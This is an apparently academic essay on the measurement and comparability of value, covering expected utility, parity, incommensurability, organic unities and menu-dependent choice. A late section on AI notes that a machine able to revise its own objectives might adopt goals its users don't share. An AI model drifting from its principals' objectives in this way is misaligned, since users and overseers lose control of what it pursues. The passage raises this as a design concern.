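Suppose enjoyment comes in units. Anna would get 100 from a sunny day at the beach, 49 from the museum and nothing from a rainy day at the beach. She is cautious, and ranks gambles by the average square root of her enjoyment. Her friend would get 100, 70 and nothing, and ranks gambles by average enjoyment. Both are indifferent between the beach and the museum when the chance of sun is 70 per cent, Anna because 0.7 × √100 = √49 and her friend because 0.7 × 100 = 70. We would give the museum a utility of 0.7 for both of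 them, though Anna's friend enjoys it much more.

The four axioms allow Anna to be cautious about enjoyment, or about good itself, because they concern only how preferences fit together, and hers are consistent. If such caution were irrational, we could rule out her case and infer amounts of good from her choices.

This matters for utilitarianism because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If everyone in a society and an impartial observer all satisfy the axioms, and the observer agrees with everyone else whenever they are unanimous, then the observer must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles needn't be amounts of well-being, so a sum of utilities needn't be a sum of well-being.

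In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) explains that Sen's criticism of Harsanyi, which Weymark had earlier formalized, treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as ordinal. The axioms constrain an ordering of gambles, and expected utility is one convenient way to represent it. The cube of expected utility would also work, since cubing preserves the order. Broome and Mathias Risse have tried to answer Sen with arguments from measurement theory. Weymark accepts that they identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it answers Sen's criticism.

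Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi in a different way. Sen's objection assumes that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity, which utility may or may not match. Greaves doubts that the word was ever so precise. If it could equally well refer to several quantities, including the one we get from gambles, there is no independent quantity that utility could fail to match. My example of 49 and 70 units of enjoyment would then be misleading, because it assumed that such units exist.

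Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) start instead with an ordering of riskless options, and ask when it can extend to an ordering of gambles that meets Harsanyi's conditions. This may show that utilitarians can accept the theorem, but someone who doubts that well-being comes in amounts will want to know where a utilitarian ordering of riskless options came from.

Wedgwood thinks the gamble model suits some kinds of value, such as instrumental value and "news value" (roughly, how welcome it would be to learn that something is true). That seems right, because how useful an umbrella is and how welcome a forecast is both depend on what is likely to happen. It is less clear why the value of something good in itself should depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

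### Comparing gaps

Anna could also say, without thinking about gambles, that the museum is a bigger improvement on a rainy beach than a sunny beach is on the museum. She is then comparing pairs of things, judging that the gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) sets out the conditions such comparisons must meet. Any two gaps must be comparable, the comparisons must be transitive, and reversing two gaps must reverse their order. There must also be enough items to mark off equal gaps, and no gap can be infinitely larger than another.

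Neighbouring gaps must also add up. Suppose Anna says that a decent café improves on a bad one by as much as a decent bed improves on a bad one, and that a superb café improves on the decent one by as much as a superb bed improves on the decent one. She then has to say that the superb café improves on the bad one by as much as the superb bed improves on the bad one. If she denies this, no set of numbers can represent her judgements. If she meets all the conditions, we get an interval scale.

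In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to use choices to compare gaps. He needed an event that Anna doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely as not, such as a dust storm on Mars. Suppose she prefers sun to rain, but doesn't mind whether she gets sun if there is a storm and rain if there isn't, or the reverse. Then she must think the chance of a storm is one half. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could take the probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, but Ramsey wanted to measure Anna's beliefs as well as her desires.

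We now offer Anna a choice between the museum and a day at the beach that will be sunny if there is a storm on Mars and rainy if there isn't. If she chooses the museum, the gap between the museum and the rainy beach is larger than the gap between the sunny beach and the museum. To build a scale, we give the sunny beach 1 and the rainy beach 0, and look for an outing that she likes as much as an even chance of the two. That outing gets 0.5. One halfway between it and the rainy beach gets 0.25, and so on. An outing so good that the sunny beach is halfway between it and the rainy beach gets 2.

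Ramsey's method still depends on Anna's attitude to risk. If she gets 100 units of enjoyment from the sun, 49 from the museum and 0 from the rain, the gap between the sun and the museum is larger than the gap between the museum and the rain, by 51 to 49. But because she is cautious, she chooses the museum, and Ramsey's test makes the second gap seem larger. Asking her to compare the gaps directly avoids this problem, though we then have to trust that she can. Wedgwood thinks that difference measurement is the plausible model for intrinsic value, the value things have in themselves.

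### "Twice as good"

People say that one thing is "twice as good" as another, but such ratios make no sense on an interval scale. Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, uses phrases like this to work out what kind of scale "good" has. We can say "Ann is 180 centimetres tall", but no unit fits in "Bill is … good". "Much better" differs in meaning from "better", so "good" seems to involve more than order. "Twice as good" also sounds fine, but "Volunteering is 1.38 times as good as donating" is odd, even though one person can be 1.38 times as tall as another.

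The linguist Daniel Lassiter thinks that "good" has an interval scale and that "twice as good" is an exaggerated way of saying "much better". He points out that "exactly twice as good" sounds wrong. Soria-Ruiz replies that "twice as hot" should then be an equally acceptable way of saying "much hotter", and it isn't. But Rast finds "two times hotter" perfectly acceptable when everyone in the conversation has Celsius in mind, so the reply depends on a disputed intuition. Soria-Ruiz also searched a large corpus of American English and found "twice as good" 113 times, "ten times better" 84 times and "a thousand times better" 63 times, but "twenty times better" only 4 times. People reporting measurements would be unlikely to say "a thousand times" more often than "twenty times", and Soria-Ruiz accepts that the most common phrases may be partly idiomatic.

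Soria-Ruiz proposes a "round ratio scale", on which ratios hold only approximately. If two cars score 2 and 1, we may replace these scores with 4.1 and 2, because the multipliers, 2.05 and 2, are close enough. We may not replace them with 6 and 2, because the multipliers would be 3 and 2, which are too far apart. The proposal covers only the goodness of things and people. For sentences such as "It is good that Camila came", Soria-Ruiz agrees with Lassiter that the scale is interval, and none of the 113 examples of "twice as good" compared facts of this kind.

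The difference is supposed to come from what happens when we combine things. Two cars together can be worth more than either alone, but combining two possibilities with "or" doesn't add their values. If it is as good for a card to be a spade as a heart, and as good to be a spade as a diamond, then it is as good to be a spade as a red card. The card example is convincing, but the car example is less so, because two mediocre cars may be more worth having than one good one without being a better car.

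### One scale or several?

Rast doubts that we can learn from how people talk what kind of scale value has. He argues that "twice as good" makes literal sense only if the kind of goodness in question already has a suitable scale. He also shows that ranks alone could explain the phrase. Suppose a reviewer ranks four phones and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, from best to worst. The best phone could then be called "twice as good" as the third because it has twice as many points. One phone might be "much better" than another if the difference in their ranks, divided by the number of phones, is above some threshold.

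This shows that the phrases don't prove there is a cardinal scale, meaning an interval or ratio scale. But it has odd results as an account of what people mean. If the reviewer adds a fifth phone worse than the others, the best phone has 5 points and the third has 3, so the best is no longer twice as good as the third. If a shop has only two tiles, their ranks always differ by 1, so "slightly prettier" and "much prettier" mean the same thing. Rast could say that customers also have other tiles in mind, but then we need to know which ones.

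Rast's main claim is that "better than" has no single scale type, because it stands in for comparisons along many dimensions. If one runner is 1.38 times as fast as another, it can make sense in a race to call her 1.38 times better, because speed has a ratio scale. Nobody can take "Democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy" literally, and changing the number to 2 or 10 doesn't help. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, but we can't work out how much better from the rule that we should pay our debts.

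Most choices mix such dimensions. Someone choosing bathroom tiles may care about what they cost, how easy they are to replace and how they look. Cost has a ratio scale, but Rast sees no good evidence that looks have anything more than a ranking. Suppose one set of tiles costs $400 and a prettier set costs $600. If we know only which set is prettier, not by how much, we can't work out whether it is worth the extra $200. Rast admits this is a serious drawback of his view, but says assuming a stronger scale because we need one is wishful thinking. The buyer may give a number if we press her, but that doesn't show that beauty came in amounts before we asked.

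### Are there magnitudes of value?

Nebel discusses a more optimistic view from Bykvist, who thinks that we should combine amounts of value themselves instead of the lives, paintings or people that have them. On this view, amounts of value exist in the way that realists think lengths exist. A length of two metres exists whether or not any object is that long, and there could likewise be an amount of goodness that nothing has.

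This makes some ordinary comparisons easier to understand. "I could have been better than I am" doesn't mean that I could have been better than myself. It means that there is a greater amount of goodness that I could have had. "Twice as good" also gets a simple definition. If x has value v and y has positive value w, then x is twice as good as y when

v = w ⊕ w,

where ⊕ combines amounts of value. We don't need to find a second copy of y or a way to join it to the first. That helps with a rare stamp, which would lose some of its value if we made copies of it. Two amounts of value can combine in a regular way even if two stamps don't.

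Realism about amounts of value requires us to accept a large number of abstract objects and a way of combining them that we can't define in more basic terms. There may have to be separate amounts for moral value, beauty, usefulness and every other kind of value that doesn't reduce to another. A realist can reply that mathematicians accept sets, which are also abstract, because sets are so useful.

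Nebel objects that he does not understand what combining two amounts of well-being would be, apart from combining the things that have them. We understand adding one metre to two metres partly because we can lay rods end to end. If we explain ⊕ by joining lives or facts, the problems with joining them return. If we don't, we can say what it would mean for one life to be twice as good as another, but we have no way to find out whether it is.

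## What if two goods cannot be ranked?

We can often say which of two lives is better, even if it makes no sense to say that one is twice as good as the other. But some things seem impossible even to rank. Many people would say that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but would also deny that they were exactly equal. If these people are right, some of the things we value don't even form an ordinal scale.

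### No common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon. Yet the diagonal is longer, by a factor of about 1.618. In her 1997 essay *Introduction*, the philosopher Ruth Chang makes the similar point that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. We can therefore rank two things without a common unit to measure them.

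Some writers call two items incommensurable when they merely lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for the stronger claim that neither item is better and they aren't equally good. The two claims are easily confused. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on giving AI systems human values, starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This doesn't follow if Berlin meant only that liberty and equality lack a common unit. A town without such a unit might still rank every policy on its list and number them in order. The conclusion requires that the town can't rank some pairs of policies.

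Other pairs of goods seem impossible to rank only until we say in what respect we are comparing them. Nobody can say whether cheese is simply better than chalk, but cheese is a better housewarming present. Chang calls the respect in which we compare things a "covering value" and holds that every comparison needs one. Philosophers disagree about the cases that stay hard after we name the covering value.

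### A ten-dollar raise

Anna could have a successful career as a lawyer or as an orchestral clarinettist. She knows a great deal about both, and judges that neither would be better. Then the orchestra offers her ten dollars a year more. The clarinet career is now slightly better than it was, but Anna still doesn't think it is better than the legal career.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this pair of careers famous, and Chang named the reasoning the small improvement argument. Let L be the legal career, C the clarinet career and C+ the clarinet career with the raise. Anna's judgements are:

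1. Neither C nor L is better than the other.
2. C+ is better than C.
3. C+ is not better than L.

If C and L were equally good, anything better than C would also be better than L, just as a grain of sand tips a balanced scale. C+ would then be better than L, which contradicts the third judgement. So C and L aren't equally good.

The argument rules out only equality. It assumes that neither career is better, and Anna could be wrong about that. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, also suspect that it proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to ask whether the first candidate's CV would have been better with one more class taught, but if the argument works, the chair seems to have to answer that question. One explanation they offer is that people often use "equally good" loosely, ignoring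 small differences, and switch to a finer standard halfway through the argument when someone mentions the ten dollars.

### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. The main argument for this is about trade-offs. Suppose law is more secure and music more absorbing. One career could be better overall, or the two exactly equal, only if there were a correct rate of exchange between security and absorption, and nothing seems to determine one. Dorr and colleagues find the same reasoning in Amartya Sen's work on inequality. Sen thought that we can rank two distributions of income when all aspects of inequality give the same ranking, but perhaps not when they give different ones.

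If two goods can't be compared, it's hard to see how Anna could have a good reason for her choice. Chang imagines a judge who must give first prize in a piano competition to Anastice or Beatrice. The judge can't justify the decision by saying that Anastice played his favourite Chopin. He has to say how the two compare in musical talent, so if they can't be compared, he can't justify choosing either.

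Chang herself thinks such pairs are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her argument, which uses a series of sculptors. The series begins with Michelangelo, and each sculptor is slightly less creative than the last, until we reach one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. A small difference in a single respect shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable. If we work back one sculptor at a time, Mozart therefore remains comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. If neither man is more creative and they aren't equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

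Rabinowicz (2008) points out in *Value Relations* that this looks dangerously like the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if we keep going we end up calling a single grain a heap. If "comparable" is as vague as "heap", each step from sculptor to sculptor can look harmless even though the conclusion is false. So Chang has to show that vagueness isn't what makes these cases hard.

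### Vague, or always comparable?

John Broome thinks that two goods can seem impossible to rank because "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better career" may be vague in the same way. If so, one of Anna's careers is better than the other or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which of these is true.

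Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose the clarinettist's salary rises from nothing to a million dollars while the legal career stays the same. The legal career is better at the lowest salary, and the clarinet career is better at the highest. Suppose also that there is a range of salaries in between at which neither career is better and they aren't equal. It is hard to believe that this range ends at an exact cent, so near its upper end there should be salaries at which the legal career is definitely not better, but it is indeterminate whether the clarinet career is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that the clarinet career is better at these salaries, since it has some claim to be better and the legal career has none. But then the salaries weren't borderline, and the range has a sharp end. Broome concludes that no such range exists.

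Dorr and colleagues agree with much of his diagnosis but reject the principle. In their counterexample (the weights are mine), someone is soldering a 5-kilogram crown onto a 100-kilogram statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue isn't lighter than 100 kilograms, and it isn't definitely false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. The same reasoning implies that it is lighter than 105 kilograms. But for its weight to be between the two, only some of the crown would have to belong to the statue, which nobody believes.

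The vagueness reading can hold without the principle. We need the concept of vagueness anyway, and it explains Anna's hesitation without a fourth relation. Chang replies that we may settle a borderline case by stipulation, whereas a court can't decide where to place a foster child by picking a more precise definition of "best interests". The difference is real, but it may come from the high stakes. A court would be just as wrong to toss a coin over whether a frail defendant is fit to stand trial, even though "fit" is clearly vague.

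Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further and argue that the logic of comparison rules out unrankable pairs. If we can assess two things for some quality, they say, then one has it at least as much as the other. When we hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. This inference would be a mistake if the two papers could be unrankable. Not every relation allows such an inference. For example, it is absurd to say "My carburettor isn't part of your computer, so your computer is part of my carburettor."

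Their other main argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose a long line of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last, runs from careers that aren't good to good ones. Somewhere in the line, a career that isn't good comes just before one that is. If the ten-dollar example works at every salary, some legal career can't be ranked against either of these two. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't good, and if it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, we can rank it against one of them.

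Believers in unrankable careers could say that the example fails at the line between good and not good, but Dorr and colleagues can repeat the argument for "very good" and "among the best", and each repetition would require another exception. The alternative is to deny that good careers are always better than careers that aren't good. I find Dorr and colleagues' argument more troubling than the one about Taylor's paper, because this principle seems obvious even to someone who has never thought about comparability. Still, the argument wouldn't help Anna choose, because she would learn only that one career is better or that the two are equal, not which of these is true or which career is better.

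### Preferred in every permissible ordering

Rabinowicz shows how parity could exist without any new kind of preference. He builds on the old idea that one thing is better than another when we ought to prefer it. Joshua Gert added that a preference is sometimes permitted but not required. Anna might be required to prefer the clarinet career with the raise to the same career without it, but be free to prefer either music or law.

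Gert gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one item as better than another when its whole range lies above the other's. Rabinowicz uses a choice between trips to Australia and South Africa to show that this can't be right. Adding a $100 bonus improves either trip, but doesn't make it better than the other trip without a bonus. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it, so the range with the bonus must start above the top of the range without it. But Australia with the bonus isn't better than South Africa without one, so South Africa's range must reach at least as high as that starting point. Without bonuses, South Africa's range therefore has a higher top than Australia's. The same argument with the countries swapped shows that Australia's has the higher top, which is a contradiction.

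The ranges leave out the fact that preferences for the two Australian trips rise and fall together. Rabinowicz therefore considers whole orderings of all the items, and collects every ordering that a rational person may have. An ordering may have gaps, where the person neither prefers one item nor is indifferent. He then defines the relations between x and y as follows:

| Relation | Condition on the permissible orderings |
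|---|---|
| x is better than y | every ordering ranks x above y |
| x and y are equally good | every ordering is indifferent between them |
| x and y are on a par | some ordering ranks x above y, and another ranks y above x |
| x and y are incomparable | every ordering has a gap between them |

There are 15 possibilities in all. One can take four attitudes to a pair (preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and no attitude), and at least one must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of permissible attitudes. Rabinowicz thinks pairs that are incomparable in his strict sense are easy to find among different kinds of thing, since it makes no sense to prefer a person to a state of affairs, or the reverse. He is less sure that any exist when the same covering value applies to both items. His most promising example of that kind is a parent who must choose which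 child to save, though he wonders whether it is reason or morality that forbids a preference.

### Two criteria and a range of weights

Suppose an employer scores two candidates on productivity and teamwork. Option 1 scores (8, 3) and option 2 scores (4, 8). The employer thinks that productivity deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and that no weight in this range is more correct than another. If w is the weight on productivity, the totals are

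option 1: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

option 2: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w.

They are equal when w = 5/9, or about 0.556. Below that option 2 is ahead, and above it option 1 is.

| Weight on productivity | Option 1 (8, 3) | Improved option 1 (8.2, 3) | Option 2 (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.08 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.12 | 5.6 |

Raising option 1 to (8.2, 3) improves it at every weight but moves the crossing point to about 0.543, so the ranking still reverses within the range. To rank higher throughout the range, option 1 would need to score more than 11.5 for productivity or more than about 5.3 for teamwork. In Rabinowicz's terms, the two options are on a par.

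No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give one option a higher number than another exactly when the first is better. Neither of the original options is better than the other, so they would have the same number. The improved option 1 is neither better nor worse than option 2, so it would have that number too. But it is better than the original option 1, so its number would also have to be higher.

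We can represent this case with a set of utility functions, one for each permissible weight, if we count an option as better only when every function scores it higher. Here the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 are enough, because an option that scores higher at both ends also scores higher at every weight in between. Each option then has a pair of numbers, which is one of several forms a value can take besides a single number. If we kept only the function for 0.5, we would still rank two options correctly whenever all the functions agree, but we would also rank option 2 higher, by 6.0 to 5.5, even though the functions disagree.

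The same arithmetic fits the view that "better" is vague. On this view, each weight is one way of making the word precise. At every weight, the first option is better than, worse than or equal to the second, so it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, but indeterminate which. Rabinowicz says that none of them holds. We can't use the arithmetic to decide between these views.

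They do illustrate the dispute with Dorr and colleagues. Suppose we call a candidate good if its total is at least 5.5 at every permissible weight. Option 2 is then good and option 1 isn't, yet option 2 isn't better. Dorr and colleagues also object to how the model treats "at least as good". If the permissible weights ran only from 5/9 to 0.6, the options would be equal at one end of the range and option 1 would score higher at every other weight. On Rabinowicz's definitions, option 1 would then be at least as good as option 2, but not vice versa, and option 1 still wouldn't be better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this, but Dorr and colleagues are not.

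### Should machines hand hard choices to people?

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that AI systems fit human values badly because their designers make two mistakes. They replace values with stand-ins that aren't values, as when Amazon's recruitment software looked for people who resembled past hires instead of the best candidates. They also assume that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A machine built on that assumption can recommend the first option, recommend the second or toss a coin. Chang's "Parity Framework" adds a fourth output, which tells people that the choice is hard.

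In her example, a hiring system finds that Arun is more productive and Bing is more creative and a better colleague, and reports that they are on a par. The hiring committee may then commit itself to productivity. If it does, the system gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, without changing the rankings it has already delivered. If Arun and Bing had the scores of options 1 and 2, the commitment would cut the permissible weights to those above 5/9. This also affects later candidates. Charlie at (6, 5) and Delicia at (5, 6) would have been a hard case before the commitment, because their ranking reverses at a weight of 0.5. Now the system ranks Charlie first without alerting anyone.

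For this reason Chang insists that the commitment must be real. A committee will get rankings that don't match its values if it only pretends to value productivity, or if the machine predicts its commitment. If the committee "drifts", choosing Arun without committing to productivity, the system should keep treating such pairs as hard. Chang accepts that the framework rules out full automation wherever hard choices are common, and that it may be too slow for some uses. *The Parity Model*, an undated account from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simplified versions of the framework.

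Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that systems built to optimise objectives can recognise a hard choice. A system that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie. Another common method keeps an option unless a rival beats it on one criterion and does at least as well on the others. This method keeps both options when their scores are (8, 3) and (4, 8), but also when they are (8, 3) and (1, 4), even though the first option in the second pair wins easily at every permissible weight. The method therefore can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

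Language models can label a choice as hard, but Wang argues that they do so by predicting text, not by weighing the options themselves. They could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard. Wang thinks this is impractical because few people reliably distinguish "neither is better" from "they are equal" or "I don't know", and a record of which option someone picked doesn't show which of these she meant. The argument is conceptual: Wang doesn't test any models, and it doesn't show that machines in general can't detect hard choices. Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and having it prefer an option only when all of them rank that option higher. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. This applies Rabinowicz's model to system design, and for the two candidates, reward models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would be enough.

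It is less clear what the system should do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that how the options compare never makes it permissible to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin, though an outside reason, such as lack of time, may. Wang disagrees. A traveller may find it hard to choose between cheap Lisbon and Gaudí's Barcelona, and picking one at random seems fine. A coin seems wrong for the student in Sartre's story who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother, perhaps because that choice is so important. But both choices have the same structure, so the traveller is a good counterexample to Chang's general claim.

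Handing the choice to a person isn't always possible either. A self-driving car that returned control to the driver at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. Wang considers letting machines resolve such choices by revising their own objectives, just as the student might choose by deciding what sort of person to be. But no known technology lets machines do this as people do, and a machine with this ability might adopt objectives its users don't share.

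People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance, by choosing a rule. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives patients in different regions more equal access, but it adds transport time and risk. The researchers identified the policies that were worse than some other policy on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers have chosen one, the software produces a single ranked list of patients for each liver, including patients the policymakers might have found impossible to rank.

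## Why is it hard to state the value of a thing apart from its context?

The employer who compared two candidates gave each of them fixed scores, so an 8 for productivity stayed an 8 whoever else applied. Much of what people value doesn't seem to have a fixed score. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and Anna's lentil stew may have been worth more on the evening she was hungry.

An umbrella is useful only as a means, so we can compute its value by giving staying dry a fixed value and working out how much the umbrella helps in different weather. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), distinguishes such means from things that are good in themselves. Moore held that the same thing can have good effects in one place and bad effects in another, but that whatever is good in itself is so wherever it occurs. We could then try to compute value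 by listing the things that are good in themselves, giving each a number and adding the numbers, though Moore warned that the sum would often be wrong.

### Wholes and their parts

Moore's example is someone looking at a beautiful object. He thought the object has little value, perhaps none, if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone isn't worth much either, since people are aware all day of things that don't matter. But he thought that being aware of something beautiful is very valuable, far more so than the two parts added together. Philosophers call a whole like this an organic unity.

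The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a case from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross that tests addition more directly. Suppose there are two people, one good and one bad, and one of them is happy and the other unhappy. Ross thought it better if the good person is the happy one. But both situations contain the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, so a method that only adds up their values must rate the two situations equally.

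Moore insisted that the parts keep their own value inside the whole. To think otherwise, he said, is like concluding that because there are two stones, each stone is two. His view is harder to accept when someone takes pleasure in another person's pain, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*. Suppose a pleasure would normally be worth 5, but taking it in another's pain is worth −10. Moore would say that the pleasure is still worth 5 and that the combination contributes −15. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Jonathan Dancy argues that the value of the pleasure itself changes with the context, so that here it is worth −10. He appeals to a link between values and reasons. If the sadist's pleasure were still worth 5, we would presumably have some reason to be glad of it, and it seems we have none.

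Both accounts give −10, and we could fit either to any other total, so we can't use the arithmetic to choose between them. On both accounts, we can't work out what pleasure contributes here just from knowing what it is worth elsewhere.

A defender of addition can reply that we chose the wrong parts. Every method of adding has to specify which parts count. If three independent goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, the total should be 60. But each pair is also a part of the whole, and adding the pairs' values (30, 40 and 50) as well would give 180. Some philosophers therefore add only the values of certain basic items. If "pleasure in another's pain" is a basic item worth −10, addition works again because we never have to score the pleasure separately.

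This makes the list of items longer, because pleasure in a friend's success and pleasure in a deserved punishment may need separate entries. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks how the value of a life is related to the value of its days. The simplest answer is that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. But if the order of the days also matters, the basic item may have to be the entire life, and its value could not be calculated by adding up the days.

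### Valued for its own sake because of its history

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two ideas that people often treat as one: that a thing is valuable for its own sake, and that it is valuable because of what it is like in itself. A thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means. It has intrinsic value if its value comes from its internal properties, and extrinsic value if its value comes from its relations to other things. This leaves open whether something can be valuable as an end because of its relations. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists several philosophers who think it can.

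Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which someone might treasure for its own sake, but only because of its role in her life. Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, suggests the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Suppose a museum keeps this pen next to another that is physically identical. If Lincoln's pen is more valuable, a curator who can save only one from a fire needs the museum's records to know which to save, because she can't tell the pens apart by examining them.

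Ross would have said that a pen that played a part in history has no final value itself. The fact that it played that part has final value, and the pen is valuable only because of its connection with that fact. Critics think this distorts what people care about, since visitors come to see the pen itself. The dispute makes little difference to anyone trying to compute the pen's value, because the description of the pen has to include its history on either view.

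### Reasons that change sides

Dancy makes a similar claim about reasons for acting. According to his "holism", a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all.

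This is different from being outweighed. When the employer preferred the better colleague, productivity still counted in the other candidate's favour. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. For someone who has taken it, the fact that a thing looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue, not a weak reason to believe that it is red. Likewise, wiping a tired man's brow is considerate, but Dancy thinks that is no reason to do it if the man is tired from torturing someone.

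The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can depend on context, but deny that this rules out general principles. One of their examples in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) is the view that, roughly, pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. On this view, pleasure doesn't always count, but the rule has no exceptions. Schroeder makes the general point in *A Matter of Principle* (2007) that a rule could sort all possible cases by whether a feature counts for an act, against it or not at all.

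Dancy answers first that the conditions may keep multiplying. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the act would be immoral or someone extracted the promise by threats, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Second, he argues that even a complete list of conditions wouldn't be a reason. The absence of threats, for example, doesn't count in favour of keeping a promise but only allows the promise to count. A programmer could ignore this second answer, even if it is right about reasons, because a program can give the right verdict without labelling which inputs were reasons and which were conditions.

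The first answer is a greater threat to computation. Dancy thinks there is no limit to the number of properties that can matter on some occasion, and Margaret Little, another particularist, includes even the colour of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge reply that a utilitarian can agree about shoelaces, since their colour could affect people's happiness, and so can anyone who thinks we should keep promises, since someone could promise to wear red ones. Particularists need the stronger claim that such features can matter directly. According to *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007), they also hold that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason, or how several reasons combine. Berker argues that this undermines their position, because if nobody can state how reasons add up to a verdict, it is unclear what it means for one of them to "count in favour".

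### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, shows how context can change even a simple choice. A dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

Let C(M) be what she chooses from a menu M, x be taking nothing, y be taking a particular apple, and z be taking the other one. Her choices are

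C({x, y}) = x and C({x, y, z}) = y.

They violate a condition that economists call contraction consistency, or property α. If someone chooses an option from a menu, she must also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, for a choice of a single option,

if C(A) = y, and B is part of A and contains y, then C(B) = y.

The guest chose y over x when z was available, so removing z, which she didn't choose, shouldn't have made her switch to x. No utility function can represent both choices, because choosing x requires u(x) > u(y) and choosing y requires u(y) > u(x).

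Sometimes the condition seems right. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes someone who prefers apple pie to brownies, but switches to brownies after hearing that there is also crème caramel. People in laboratory experiments do make choices like this, but we would want to know why before calling them reasonable. The guest's choices have the same form, but they aren't puzzling, because she follows the rule "don't take the last one" both times. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as her aims, values or norms.

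Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss another of Sen's examples. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when he offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the longer menu. An afternoon with him may have been a bad idea all along, so her judgement of its value has to change, but the value itself does not have to. In the apple example, by contrast, the guest learns nothing about the first apple from seeing the second, but the second makes it polite to take the first, so the value of taking it changes.

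### Writing the context into the outcome

The usual fix is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Taking an apple" can mean taking the last apple or taking one and leaving another for somebody else. If taking the last apple has a utility of −1, taking nothing 0, and taking an apple while leaving another 2, the guest picks the best available outcome both times. Her choices no longer violate property α, because the outcome she turned down when there was one apple is different from the one she chose when there were two.

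But the same method works for everyone. We can say, for example, that the other diner prefers pie-when-there-are-only-brownies to brownies-when-there-is-only-pie. If we write the whole menu into every outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so nobody can violate property α. Baccelli and Mongin object that the property then holds only trivially.

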